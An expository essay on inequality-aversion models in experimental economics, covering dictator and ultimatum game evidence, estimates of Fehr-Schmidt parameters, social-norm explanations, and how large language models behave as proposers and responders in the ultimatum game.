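The ordinary dictator game can't show whether people care about efficiency, because the total is $10 whatever the dictator does. The ultimatum game also makes it hard to separate motives, because a responder who rejects a low offer both removes a gap and punishes the person who made the offer. Charness and Rabin argued that the experiments behind the inequality models had nearly always combined these motives, and they designed 29 simple games to separate them. Their 467 participants, in Barcelona and Berkeley, made 1,697 decisions.

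In one game, Berkeley participants chose between giving both players 400 units of laboratory money, worth $4, and keeping 400 for themselves while the other player received 750. They earned the same amount either way, so even a slight dislike of being behind should have led them to choose equality. Only 31 per cent of the 26 participants did so.

Those 69 per cent need not have cared about the total, since a selfish person is indifferent between the two outcomes. In another version, the option with the larger total gave the other player 750 but the chooser only 375. About half the participants in each city chose it, giving up 25 units to increase the other player's lead. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, anyone who made this choice has an α below −1/15.

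In one game, the chooser could take 200 while the other player got 800, or leave both with nothing. A responder in an ultimatum game faces the same payoffs after a 20 per cent offer, but here nobody had made an offer. All 36 participants took the 200. Under Fehr and Schmidt's calibration, 70 per cent of people should have chosen to leave both players with nothing.

Neither a wish to avoid being behind nor a wish to punish unfair proposers fully explains why responders reject low offers. Charness and Rabin ran versions in which the other player had passed up an equal split, leaving the chooser to pick between an unequal split and nothing for both. Only 9 to 12 per cent chose nothing for both, whereas ordinary responders reject 20 per cent offers much more often.

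When Charness and Rabin fitted a single pair of weights to 903 decisions, they found a β of about 0.42 and an α of about 0.01, indistinguishable from zero. On average, their participants cared about people who had less than they did and largely ignored those who had more. Charness and Rabin did not claim that this disproved inequality aversion. They acknowledged that Fehr and Schmidt's theory requires only some people to be averse to inequality, and that an average across all participants can hide a sizeable minority who are.

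Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel (2004) tested the models with groups of three, and Fehr and Charness summarise the results. The person choosing received the same amount whatever she chose, so selfishness could not affect her decision. Such a choice can separate other motives. For example, if she receives $8, she might have three options for the other two people: $20 and $3, which gives the highest total; $16 and $5, which is best for the poorest person; or $12 and $4, which gives her exactly a third of the total and the smallest average distance from the others. The Fehr-Schmidt and Bolton-Ockenfels models both predict that an inequality-averse person will choose $12 and $4.

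The roughly 380 economics and business students in Engelmann and Strobel's study mostly tried to raise the total payoff or help the poorest person. A wish to reduce inequality, as the two models define it, played no significant role in their choices.

Ernst Fehr, Michael Naef and Klaus Schmidt replied in 2006 that the result depended on who took part. Most of the economics and business students in their study preferred the larger total to the more equal division. Other groups, including students of other subjects and junior bank employees, mostly preferred equality. Their finding is a serious objection to generalising from economics students, but it does not fully explain Charness and Rabin's results. Forty-eight per cent of participants in Barcelona, most of whom studied economics or business, paid to raise the total even though this increased inequality, as did 50 per cent in Berkeley,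 where participants came from a wider range of subjects. However, both samples were small and consisted mostly of students.

### Why one choice identifies so little

Economists estimate a person's α and β by looking for values that would make her observed choices the best ones available to her, a method called structural estimation. It works only if different values would have led to different choices, and in the ordinary dictator game they often don't. A dictator who gives nothing might have a β of 0, 0.2 or 0.49. Her α can't be estimated from her choice either, because she never has less than the recipient.

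Experimenters can narrow down a dictator's β by changing the price of giving. Suppose a dictator has ten tokens, each worth $1 to her but $3 to the recipient. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, passing a token costs her $1 and narrows the gap by $4, so she gives if β is above 0.25. She stops after 2.5 tokens, when both players have $7.50. In general, if each token is worth *m* dollars to the recipient, she gives when β is above 1/(1 + *m*). If she gives nothing when *m* is 1 but equalises the payoffs when *m* is 3, her β must be between 0.25 and 0.5. Testing more prices can narrow the range further.

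Prices also separate motives. Imagine three people:

- Ann has a β of 0.3. She gives nothing at the ordinary price and 2.5 tokens when they triple.
- Bea is an altruist who puts a weight of 0.7 on her own money and 0.3 on the recipient's, with no concern for equality. She gives nothing at the ordinary price but all ten tokens when they triple, since each then adds 0.9 to her utility and costs her 0.7.
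- Cara splits the tokens evenly because half is a focal point, so she gives five at either price, even though the recipient ends up with $15 and she has only $5 when the tokens triple.

The ordinary game can't distinguish Ann from Bea, or Cara from someone with a β of 0.8, but adding one more price is enough to tell them all apart.

Varying the price of giving, even over a wide range, does not show whether someone would pay to make a richer person poorer. Experimenters also need to offer choices that raise or lower both payoffs together, such as whether to reject an offer. Fehr and Charness therefore recommend giving participants many choices of both kinds, with one person deciding alone so that fear of rejection and the wish to retaliate do not affect the decision.

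Rudolf Kerschbamer's equality equivalence test, published in 2015, applies this idea. Participants repeatedly choose between a fixed equal allocation and various unequal ones, some of which put them behind and others ahead. For example, a participant might choose between $10 for each player and an allocation that gives the other player $13. If she takes the unequal allocation only when her own payoff is at least $11, her α is 0.5, because 11 − 0.5 × 2 = 10. If she would take it even with $9 for herself, she is giving up $1 so that the other player gets $3 more, and her α is −0.25 or lower.

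### Estimates for people

Nunnari and Pozzi collected 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. They gave more weight to precise estimates, accounted for several estimates coming from the same study, and found an average α of 0.467 and an average β of 0.331. They judged it 95 per cent likely that the true average was between 0.302 and 0.642 for α, and between 0.266 and 0.396 for β. These results suggest that people, on average, dislike both being behind and being ahead.

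The individual estimates vary widely. About 40 per cent of the estimates of α were zero or negative, and the unweighted median was only 0.12. α was larger than β in only about 40 per cent of the 140 cases with estimates of both weights, contrary to what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. How strongly a population disliked being behind was also unrelated to how strongly it disliked being ahead.

Nunnari and Pozzi checked whether researchers or journals had favoured certain results. Imprecise estimates of α were high more often than low, which can happen if studies with negative estimates go unpublished. Correcting for this possible bias reduced α to 0.34 and raised β to about 0.40. They did not find the evidence of bias compelling, partly because some experiments can't produce a negative α.

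The kind of experiment matters more. Fehr and Charness use a slightly different version of the same meta-analysis and divide the estimates into those from dictator experiments, where one person decides alone, and those from experiments where both players' choices affect the outcome. The last column of the table shows the smallest share that a responder with that row's α would accept.

| Estimates | α | β | Minimum acceptable offer |
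|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt's calibration, average | 0.850 | 0.315 | 31% |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, all estimates | 0.467 | 0.331 | 24% |
| Fehr and Charness, dictator experiments | 0.266 | 0.387 | 17% |
| Fehr and Charness, strategic games | 0.727 | 0.214 | 30% |

Estimates of α are nearly three times as large in strategic games as in non-strategic ones such as the dictator game. Nunnari and Pozzi think this is because α in strategic games reflects reciprocity as well as a dislike of being behind. Someone fitting the Fehr-Schmidt function can't distinguish a responder who rejects $2 to punish a mean proposer from one who strongly dislikes being behind. Fehr and Charness regard the dictator estimates as the cleaner measure of preferences over outcomes.

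An average also doesn't describe a typical person. Every β in the table is below 0.5, so the linear model predicts that a population of average people would give nothing in the ordinary dictator game. Participants actually give a fifth or more on average, either because some have a β well above 0.5 or because the linear model is wrong for many of them.

Researchers also sort people into types. In the studies that Fehr and Charness gathered, Kerschbamer's test classified people as inequality-averse if they disliked both being behind and being ahead, and as altruistic if they valued the other person's payoff in at least one of those positions and never valued it negatively. Inequality-averse people made up 7 to 12 per cent of the student samples and 23 to 68 per cent of the broad population samples. Selfish people made up 29 to 58 per cent of the student samples and 5 to 20 per cent of the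 broad ones.

These differences support the complaint that students are a poor guide to everyone else. But the broad samples also differ greatly from each other, with inequality-averse people making up 23 per cent of a Danish sample, 42 per cent of an American one and 65 per cent of a German one. The test classifies people by the direction of their choices, so someone who would give up very little to avoid being behind can count as the same type as someone who would give up a lot. This may be one reason Nunnari and Pozzi found no significant difference between students and other adults in the average size of α or β. They also had few studies of non-students.

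Other researchers have used a statistical procedure to group participants without specifying the types in advance. In one Danish and two Swiss samples, this produced an inequality-averse group, an altruistic group and a mostly selfish group. The inequality-averse group was the largest in every sample, with 37 to 51 per cent of participants.

### Whether one person is consistent across games

If α and β describe a person, the values that fit her choices in one game should predict her choices in another. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann (2011) tested this by having the same people play four games. They estimated α from the lowest offer each person would accept in an ultimatum game. They estimated β from a modified dictator game with a series of choices between £20 for the dictator alone and an equal amount for both players. Someone indifferent between keeping the £20 and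 both players getting £12 has a β of 0.4, because 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 12.

The average α was 1.18 and the average β was 0.47. Nunnari and Pozzi note that the two parameters were uncorrelated. Blanco and her colleagues then used each person's values to predict her choices in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moved first, and in a game where players contributed to a common fund. The model predicted the group's behaviour reasonably well, but individuals' behaviour considerably less well.

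Both results can hold at once. Suppose the estimates imply that 40 out of 100 people will share in a new game, and 40 do. The group prediction is perfect. But if only 16 of the people who share are among the 40 predicted to, the individual predictions are no better than chance.

One explanation is that the estimates are noisy, since a person's α here depends on a single minimum acceptable offer, which might be different the following week. Another is that people have no fixed α and β, and different situations bring out different motives. Retaliation, for example, may affect the minimum offer someone accepts but not how much she pays into a common fund. Researchers need to measure the same people repeatedly to tell these explanations apart. When the German sample took Kerschbamer's test, the inequality-averse share was 65 per cent in 2016 and 68 per cent in 2018. These figures suggest a stable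 population, but they would look the same if many individuals had changed type in both directions.

### The dispute over the calibration

Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked, who had defended selfish backward induction in 1985, criticised the Fehr-Schmidt model in a 2010 article, *Experimental Economics: Where Next?* They objected to choosing parameters to fit one set of results and then presenting the fit with other results as a success. They also complained that later papers on contract design had used a different distribution of types.

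In their 1999 article, Fehr and Schmidt counted the result of the market game with competing proposers among those that their assumed distribution of α and β could explain. But the model predicts the same outcome in that game for any α and β, even if both are zero for everyone, so the result does not support the values they chose.

Their choice of 0.6 for the highest β is also hard to justify from ultimatum offers, because a proposer with any β above 0.5 offers half. But the exact value matters for another experiment they tried to explain. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had groups of four contribute to a common fund, and each dollar contributed paid 40 cents to every member. Players could then pay to punish one another, and about 80 per cent ended up contributing everything they had. In the model, the players who enforce this cooperation need a β of at least 0.6 (1 − 0.4), so a β of 0.55 would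 fit the ultimatum offers equally well but would not explain the cooperation.

Fehr and Schmidt calculated a 61 per cent chance that a random group of four could sustain full cooperation. This figure depends on the assumption that the 40 per cent of people with a β of 0.6 are the same people who have an α of 1 or 4. If α and β were unrelated, as the later estimates suggest, the same method would give a chance of less than 25 per cent.

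In their reply, also published in 2010, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt argued that the criticism misrepresented their aims. They said they had calibrated the model to check whether one simple model could be broadly consistent with several games, and had simplified the distribution in later papers to keep the mathematics manageable. The original article supports their first point, since it describes the comparison as "rather crude" and proposes stricter tests, such as having two people who were strongly averse to inequality in other games compete as proposers. Catherine Eckel and Herbert Gintis also defended the model that year, but the four further studies they reviewed gave average values of α from 0.31 to 1.89 and of β from −0.27 to 0.80.

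The reply reasonably defends the model's main idea, that a mixture of selfish and inequality-averse people can produce fair offers in one game and very unequal ones in another. That idea does not depend on whether β is 0.55 or 0.6. The defence is much weaker for work that relies on the exact values, and Nunnari and Pozzi cite several theoretical papers that have used those values as a benchmark for predictions and policy advice.

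## What a gift in the laboratory reveals about the giver

When economists estimate β from a dictator's gifts, they assume she cares about how much money each player ends up with. Some dispute this, because people give very different amounts when an experimenter changes details that should not matter to someone who cares only about final payoffs.

Suppose three dictators each give $3 out of $10. Dora has a preference over outcomes: she wants the recipient to have more money. The Fehr-Schmidt model describes people like her. Ella is complying with a social norm, because she believes people ought to share a windfall. Fay is protecting her image, because she does not want to seem greedy to the experimenter or to herself.

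Researchers can tell these motives apart by changing the game, but not from a single gift. We would expect Dora to leave the recipient the same amount whenever she can choose from the same final payoffs. Ella should change her gift if the new situation calls for different behaviour. Fay should give less if nobody can tell what she did, or if she has an excuse for keeping the money.

### Options to take money

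One such change is to let the dictator take money as well as give it. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) describes an experiment at the University of Maryland in which every player had $5 and each dictator received another $5. One group of dictators could give up to $5. A second group could also take $1 from the other player, and a third could give or take up to $5. A fourth group had the same options as the third but had worked for the money.

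| What dictators could do | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The fall from 71 to 35 per cent is hard to explain with a preference over outcomes. A dictator who gives $1 in the first game ends with $9 and leaves the other player $6, so she prefers that to a 10–5 split. If she dislikes being ahead, she should like an 11–4 split even less, and the chance to take $1 should not change her choice. That chance should tempt only people who would otherwise have given nothing, yet it seems to have deterred about half of those who would otherwise have given.

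List suggests that the option to take money changes what it means to give nothing. In the ordinary game, giving nothing is the most selfish thing a dictator can do, and the experimenter has just handed her money and asked if she would like to share it. When she can also take, she can give nothing and still feel that she left the other player's money alone. This could change the behaviour of both Ella and Fay, and List acknowledges that his experiment can't identify the mechanism. Nicholas Bardsley had already found a similar effect with dictators who could give up to seven units or take up to two. He asked whether gifts in the dictator game are partly an artefact of participants using the choices on offer to work out what the experimenter wants.

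Still, the dictators were not completely selfish. Those in the third group could have taken $5 but took about half that on average. List concludes that people have social preferences, though not the kind the standard models describe. His first group had only 24 dictators, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the difference between the first two groups was statistically significant.

Experimenters can also present the whole game as taking. The recipient starts with the $10 and the dictator decides how much to take, so the possible final payoffs are the same as in the ordinary game. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024), a meta-analysis of 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions, found that dictators left recipients 35.5 per cent of the money in this version and gave them 27.5 per cent in the ordinary one.

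An option to take makes people less generous, while a taking game makes them more generous. Both results make sense if people think taking is worse than failing to give. The option to take makes a gift of zero look better by comparison, while in the taking game the dictator has to take the money to end up with all of it. Flage also describes a 2018 experiment by Oleg Korenok and colleagues, in which most dictators chose to play a giving game over a taking game with identical payoffs. They were willing to give up a substantial part of their money to avoid taking.

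The difference of eight percentage points is a problem for any model based only on final payoffs, but it is much smaller than the 27.5 per cent that dictators give in the ordinary game. Of the individual studies, 14 found that recipients did better in the taking game, three found that they did worse, and 16 found no significant difference. Flage says this last result was often because the studies had too few participants.

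### Money that someone has earned

In most dictator games, the experimenter gives the dictator unearned money. In List's fourth group, dictators and recipients both spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity, but dictators earned $10 and recipients $5. Two-thirds of these dictators neither gave nor took anything. Earning the money made dictators less willing to give but also less willing to take, so it did not simply make them more selfish. Most seem to have thought that each player should keep what she had earned, even though the pay was unequal for the same work.

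*Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) tested whether people give less when they have earned the money. Participants took a quiz, and their scores determined whether they had $10 or $40 to divide. Between 70 and 80 per cent of the dictators who had earned their money kept all of it, compared with fewer than one in five of those who were given it. When the money was earned and the experimenters also could not know what each dictator had done, at least 95 per cent kept everything.

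According to *A tale of two Koreas*, a study of property rights and fairness, the consensus is that dictators are more self-interested with income they have earned. Flage found that dictators also take less from recipients who earned their money, which suggests that people pay attention to who deserves it.

Defenders of inequality aversion can reasonably reply that Fehr and Schmidt never claimed that people see equal payoffs as fair when one person has done more of the work. A dictator who keeps what she earned may care a great deal about fairness. But the model can then predict her gift only if someone specifies what counts as fair in that situation, which brings it closer to a theory of social norms.

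People also make lower offers in the ultimatum game when they have earned the right to be the proposer. In an early version of *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) gave that role to the participants who did best on a current-events quiz, and described the game as a seller naming a price to a buyer. Fewer than 45 per cent of these proposers offered $4 or more out of $10, compared with over 85 per cent in the usual game. The buyer-and-seller wording accounted for much of the fall. Proposers may also have expected responders to accept less from someone who had earned the position, so the lower offers don't show that proposers cared less about fairness.

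### Hiding the decision from the experimenter

Hoffman and colleagues worried that telling participants they had "earned the right" to a role might itself encourage selfish behaviour. They also noted that the usual anonymity is incomplete, because the experimenter still knows what everyone chose. A dictator might therefore give something because she wants the experimenter to think well of her or hopes to be invited back.

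To prevent this, they designed a double-blind procedure in which neither the recipient nor the experimenter could link a decision to a person. Fourteen dictators each received a plain envelope. Twelve envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips, and the other two held 20 blank slips. Each dictator opened her envelope inside a large cardboard box, removed any ten bills or slips and sealed the rest inside, so all the returned envelopes felt equally thick. A recipient who found only blank slips couldn't be sure that anyone had kept the money, because the envelope might never have contained any.

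Two-thirds of the 36 dictators who received money gave nothing. Only four gave $3 or more, and one of those gave $9. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that gifts mostly reflect what people expect others to think or do, and that few people have a private preference for fairness.

Later evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. The double-blind procedure changed several things at once, including the instructions, the physical task and the dictator's ability to deny having had any money. The secrecy might also have suggested to participants that the experimenter expected them to keep the money. In *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!*, Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011) changed only whether the experimenter could identify participants, using the same method in three common games, and found no significant effect in any of them.

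To test whether dictators care what the recipient thinks, Koch and Normann (2005), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, compared a standard double-blind game with one in which recipients did not learn where the money had come from, and found that gifts barely differed. Even in a fully anonymous game run by Hoffman and her colleagues, about 40 per cent of dictators gave something, according to Cherry and colleagues. A wish to impress other people cannot easily explain those gifts, although some of these dictators may have wanted to think well of themselves.

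### Choosing not to know

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) studied this concern for self-image by giving dictators an excuse. In their basic game, a dictator could choose either $6 for herself and $1 for the recipient, or $5 for each. About three-quarters chose the equal split.

In a second version, the dictator still chose between $6 and $5 for herself, but she did not know what the recipient would get. The recipient's amounts were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case the $6 option gave the recipient $5. The dictator could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost.

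About 44 per cent did not click. When the payoffs were the same as in the basic game, only 38 per cent chose the equal split. Dora would have clicked, because she needs to know what the recipient gets to choose the outcome she prefers. Someone who takes the $6 without looking can tell herself that it might have been best for both players. Dana and his colleagues called this chance to make excuses "moral wiggle room" and argued that many people want to appear fair, even to themselves, more than they want a fair outcome.

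Their groups were small, with 19 dictators in the basic game and 16 in the comparable cases of the second. Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) combined the results of many such experiments and found a similar rate of avoidance, 40 per cent, but generous choices fell by about 16 percentage points, less than half the fall in the original experiment. Some participants may have skipped the button because they were in a hurry. But 60 per cent chose to look, so the experiments do not suggest that everyone who gives is looking for an excuse not to.

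### The intentions behind an unfair offer

A proposer's excuses matter too, because responders consider what else she could have offered. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) showed this in ultimatum games where the proposer chose between two offers. One was always 8 points for herself and 2 for the responder. They varied the other offer and recorded how many responders rejected the 8–2 split.

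| The proposer's alternative (proposer–responder) | Responders who rejected 8–2 |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% |
| 2–8 | 27% |
| 8–2 (no real choice) | 18% |
| 10–0 | 9% |

Responders were nearly five times as likely to reject the 8–2 offer when the proposer could have split the money equally as when the only alternative was to leave them nothing. The offer has the same consequences in all four games, so responders who cared only about payoffs would have rejected it equally often in each.

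The 18 per cent who rejected 8–2 when the proposer had no choice could not have been punishing her for an unfair decision, so their rejections are the best evidence for inequality aversion in this experiment. But Charness and Rabin found nobody willing to reject the same division when no one had proposed it. Together, these results suggest that a dislike of being behind accounts for only a minority of rejections, which fits Nunnari and Pozzi's explanation for the high estimates of α in strategic games.

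### Measuring what people think is appropriate

If social norms explain these changes, researchers need to measure the norms separately from the gifts. Otherwise, they could explain any result by saying the norm must have changed. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) proposed a way to do this.

In one experiment, participants who were not playing the game read descriptions of a dictator's possible actions and rated each on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. A participant earned money if her rating matched the most common one in her session. Her best strategy was therefore to report what she thought most people would consider appropriate, rather than report her own moral views or try to look good.

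Participants rated how appropriate each choice was in two versions of the dictator game with the same possible outcomes. In one, the dictator started with all $10. In the other, each player started with $5 and the dictator could give or take up to $5. Participants considered it less appropriate to take the recipient's $5 than to keep the whole $10, although both left the recipient with nothing. When other people played the games, recipients ended up with more money in the version that allowed taking.

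Krupka and Weber then combined money and norms in one utility function:

*U*(*a*) = *V*(π(*a*)) + γ*N*(*a*)

Here π(*a*) is the dictator's payoff from action *a*, *V* is how much she values that money, and *N*(*a*) is the action's average rating, from −1 to 1. The weight γ measures how much she cares about doing what others consider appropriate.

The formula can reproduce List's result with some invented ratings. Suppose a dictator has an extra $5 to divide, values money at one unit per dollar and has a γ of 2. If giving nothing is rated −0.8, her utility from it is 5 − 1.6 = 3.4. Giving half is rated 1, so its utility is 2.5 + 2 = 4.5, and she gives half. Now suppose she can also take $1, which is rated −1 and has a utility of 6 − 2 = 4. If giving nothing seems more acceptable by comparison and its rating rises to 0, its utility becomes 5. She then gives nothing, although she cares as much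 about money and norms as before.

The real ratings predicted how behaviour changed across several versions of the dictator game, including some from experiments that other researchers had already published. Krupka and Weber also found that the weights people put on money and on appropriateness were fairly constant across experiments. This is important evidence for the norm account, because the theory would predict very little if γ had to be set anew for every experiment.

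However, the ratings do not show why people follow a norm. People might follow it because they think it is right or because they would be embarrassed to break it. The ratings also do not rule out a preference over outcomes, since people usually rate an equal split as highly appropriate and someone averse to inequality would choose it anyway. The payment could also encourage participants to give an obvious answer that they expect from others, whether or not anyone feels bound by it. The method separates norms from outcomes best when the final payoffs are the same but the ratings differ.

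### The case that people are not purely selfish

Defenders of social preferences can accept most of this evidence. Fehr and Charness themselves call the standard games "a poor tool" for identifying the exact properties of social preferences. They argue that the games support a more modest conclusion, that most people care about more than their own money.

In each game, the player being studied has a simple choice that would earn her the most money, but many people systematically choose something else. Researchers have replicated these patterns dozens of times. People also give up money in experiments that don't involve gifts or rejected offers. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter increases the amount, and the second player decides how much to return. A selfish player would return nothing, but many players return some of the money. In another experiment,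 someone who has watched a dictator divide money with a recipient can pay to reduce the dictator's earnings. Many observers pay to punish a stingy dictator, although they gain no money by it.

This variety matters because an explanation for one game may not work for another. In the ordinary dictator game, the lowest possible gift is zero, so anyone who chooses at random or misunderstands the instructions will look generous. Random choice and confusion cannot explain why people return more when they have received more, or why observers punish stingy dictators in particular. People also gave up money in the critics' own experiments. In List's, two-thirds of dictators with earned money passed up the chance to take up to $5 more.

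But people can give up money for reasons other than concern about someone else's payoff. Ella and Fay also give up $3, and Fay would keep it if she could still feel good about herself. The replications make it very unlikely that people care only about money, but they do not show how many people are like Dora.

### Conduct outside the laboratory

If a gift reflects a lasting concern for others, people who give more in the laboratory should also be more helpful elsewhere. Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019) tested this in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*. Participants played several games, faced requests outside them, such as to give to charity or help carry some boxes, and reported good deeds from their past. Their choices in the games explained little of how they responded to the requests or of the good deeds they reported. In the earlier studies they reviewed,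 Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found that fewer than half of the reported relationships between behavior in games and behavior elsewhere were statistically significant.

Other studies do find a link, especially when the two decisions are similar. Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier (2008) compared students' donations in the laboratory with their past contributions to two charitable funds at the University of Zurich. Students who had given more to the funds also tended to give more in the experiment, although they were more generous in the laboratory overall. Axel Franzen and Sonja Pointner (2013) sent former participants letters that contained money and were addressed to someone else. People who had been generous in the dictator game were more likely to return them.

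Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt (2011) found a similar link among people who fish a shared lake in Brazil. In their daily work, those who cooperated more in an experiment used equipment with larger holes, which reduced their own catch but let young animals escape and helped preserve the stock. The experiment measured cooperation in a group, so it does not show that gifts in a dictator game would have predicted the choice of equipment.

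Inequality aversion may predict political views. In a large German sample, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Daniel Müller (2020) found that selfish participants supported redistribution less than inequality-averse or altruistic ones did, and were more likely to vote for a right-wing party. However, participants reported their own views and votes, and they could say they supported redistribution without giving up any money.

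Weak links may partly reflect poor measurement. A single gift depends on a person's mood and attention as well as her lasting character, and so does a single decision to help a stranger. If reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from lasting differences between people, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the outside behaviour)

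For example, suppose the true correlation is 0.5, one round of a game has a reliability of 0.5, and one helpful act has a reliability of 0.2. Researchers would then observe a correlation of only about 0.16. If they averaged seven rounds of the game and 14 acts for each person, and the errors were independent, the observed correlation would rise to about 0.41.

Xinghua Wang and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2023) had participants play three games on seven occasions and record their helpful behaviour every day for two weeks. Each game predicted single acts poorly, but averages across many rounds predicted averages across many acts much better. The participants described their own behaviour, so people who like to seem generous may have exaggerated it and also given more in the games. Even so, the results suggest that correlations in earlier work were low partly because studies compared one choice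 in a game with one choice outside it.

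## What language models do in the two games

Repeating a game many times is expensive with people but cheap with a language model, and researchers began doing this soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviews some of the early work. Brookins and DeBacker gave GPT-3.5 the dictator game and a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. They told it to act as an undergraduate so they could compare its choices with students'. Mei and colleagues (2024) ran six games, including the dictator and ultimatum games, with several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and compared the answers with those of human players. Both studies tested only OpenAI's models, and newer models have since replaced those, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, though researchers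 still use Mei and colleagues' human data.

### Six models in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig tested six models from five developers. They ran five on an ordinary notebook computer and the sixth, GPT-5 mini, through OpenAI's servers. The sum to be split was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000, and the other player was a person or another AI. The model either played for itself or advised a human. The table shows each model's average across the 16 combinations, with its size in billions of parameters (B) where the developer has published it. The human figures are the average offer in Oosterbeek and colleagues' meta-analysis and the offer level at which most responders refuse.

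| Player | Average offer | Minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version (32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| People | 40.4% | about 20% |

GPT-5 mini came closest to the prediction for selfish players in both roles. At the other extreme, Llama 3.2 and Mistral offered more on average than the whale hunters of Lamalera, who made the highest offers in the 15 small-scale societies. Inequality aversion can't explain these offers, because nobody in the Fehr-Schmidt model offers more than half.

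Offers differed greatly between prompts, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.3 rarely behaved like a typical person, even though its average offer of 44 per cent was close to the human average. With $10 to divide and an AI as the other player, it offered about 92 per cent when playing for itself and about 20 per cent when advising a human. DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.2 also offered less when advising someone, but the difference was much smaller.

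Four of the six models offered more to a person than to another AI, by between 7 percentage points (GPT-5 mini and Mistral) and 27 (DeepSeek). Llama 3.3 offered both about the same on average, and Gemma offered people 24 points less than AIs.

The size of the sum also mattered more than it does for people, whose offers usually fall only a little as the stakes rise. Llama 3.2's offers fell by about 13 percentage points each time the sum grew tenfold, from about 83 per cent of $10 to 44 per cent of $10,000. Llama 3.3, Mistral and DeepSeek also offered a smaller share of larger sums, while GPT-5 mini's offers hardly changed. Gemma's offers rose on average. On Araujo and Uhlig's fitted line, the offer Gemma recommended to a human facing an AI rose from almost nothing at $10 to more than 80 per cent at $10,000.

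Most models gave nearly the same answer each time they received the same prompt, so these shifts are not just random variation. The sum, the two players' identities and the ways these combine account for at least 84 per cent of the variation in four models' offers, but for much less of it in GPT-5 mini's and Mistral's. A model's average therefore depends heavily on which prompts the researchers included. If Araujo and Uhlig had used only the prompts in which the model advises a human, Llama 3.3 would have appeared rather ungenerous.

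As responders, most models would accept less than people do. GPT-5 mini would accept almost anything. Mistral and Llama 3.2 would usually accept no less than half, but Llama 3.2 would accept very little when it played for itself against another AI.

### What the offers would cost a proposer

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money the models' offers would lose. Suppose the responder accepts any offer of at least *t*. A proposer with a sum *S* can then earn at most *S* − *t*. If she offers *x*, she earns *S* − *x* when *x* is at least *t* and nothing otherwise, and the share she forgoes is

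forgone share = [(*S* − *t*) − what she earns] / (*S* − *t*)

They set *t* at 25 per cent of the sum for human responders. A proposer with $10 could earn at most $7.50, by offering $2.50. If she offers $5, she forgoes a third of that $7.50, and if she offers $2, she is rejected and forgoes all of it. For AI responders, they set *t* at the model's own average minimum acceptable offer in the same situation.

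By this measure, models playing for themselves against another AI lost between 8 per cent (GPT-5 mini) and 96 per cent (Llama 3.3) of what they could have earned. Against a person, all five models with a separate estimate lost at least 60 per cent. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models were clearly not trying to maximise the proposer's payoff.

The size of these losses depends on the assumption that *t* is a sharp and known limit. Real responders have different limits, and Güth and Kocher reported that a human proposer does best by offering 40 per cent or half. DeepSeek recommended almost exactly that when it advised one human on an offer to another, but the loss calculated for its recommendation is 31 per cent.

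The method can also estimate an almost total loss when offers are only slightly below the minimum. When GPT-5 mini advised a human who faced an AI, it recommended offering less than 2 per cent on average, and its own average minimum in that situation was below 1 per cent. The estimated loss is 96 per cent, so nearly all its offers must have fallen just short of that average minimum. A few replies with higher minimums could have raised the average, even if the minimum in most replies was no more than a single cent.

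The conclusion is much better supported for Llama 3.3. It offered another AI about $9 out of $10, although the lowest offer it would accept as responder averaged about 24 cents. No plausible guess about what the responder would accept could make $9 the most profitable offer.

### The reasons the models gave

Araujo and Uhlig sorted the models' reasons for their offers into three groups. Some followed the textbook argument. GPT-5 mini, for example, wrote that a rational responder should accept any positive amount, so 1 per cent was the best offer. Others appealed to fairness or equality. When models made the most generous offers, they usually described rejection as the main danger and a larger offer as the way to avoid it. Mistral advised a human to keep $1 and give an AI $9 because this made a payoff above zero more likely.

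Models often mentioned fairness as a means of getting an offer accepted. Many still mentioned it when a different sum or opponent led them to abandon equal splits.

Some models also misapplied game theory. They called the ultimatum game "zero-sum", although a rejection leaves both players with nothing, or recommended tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, in a one-round game. Araujo and Uhlig also object to the claim that a very generous split is a Nash equilibrium. Such a split can be a Nash equilibrium if the responder plans to reject anything less, but it is not subgame-perfect.

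In the January 2026 version of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig suggested that assistant training may have made some models too polite to bargain well. The abstract of a later version focuses more on the models' stated reasons. It calls their reasoning puzzling to a human observer, because offers that look altruistic "actually reflect acceptance risk".

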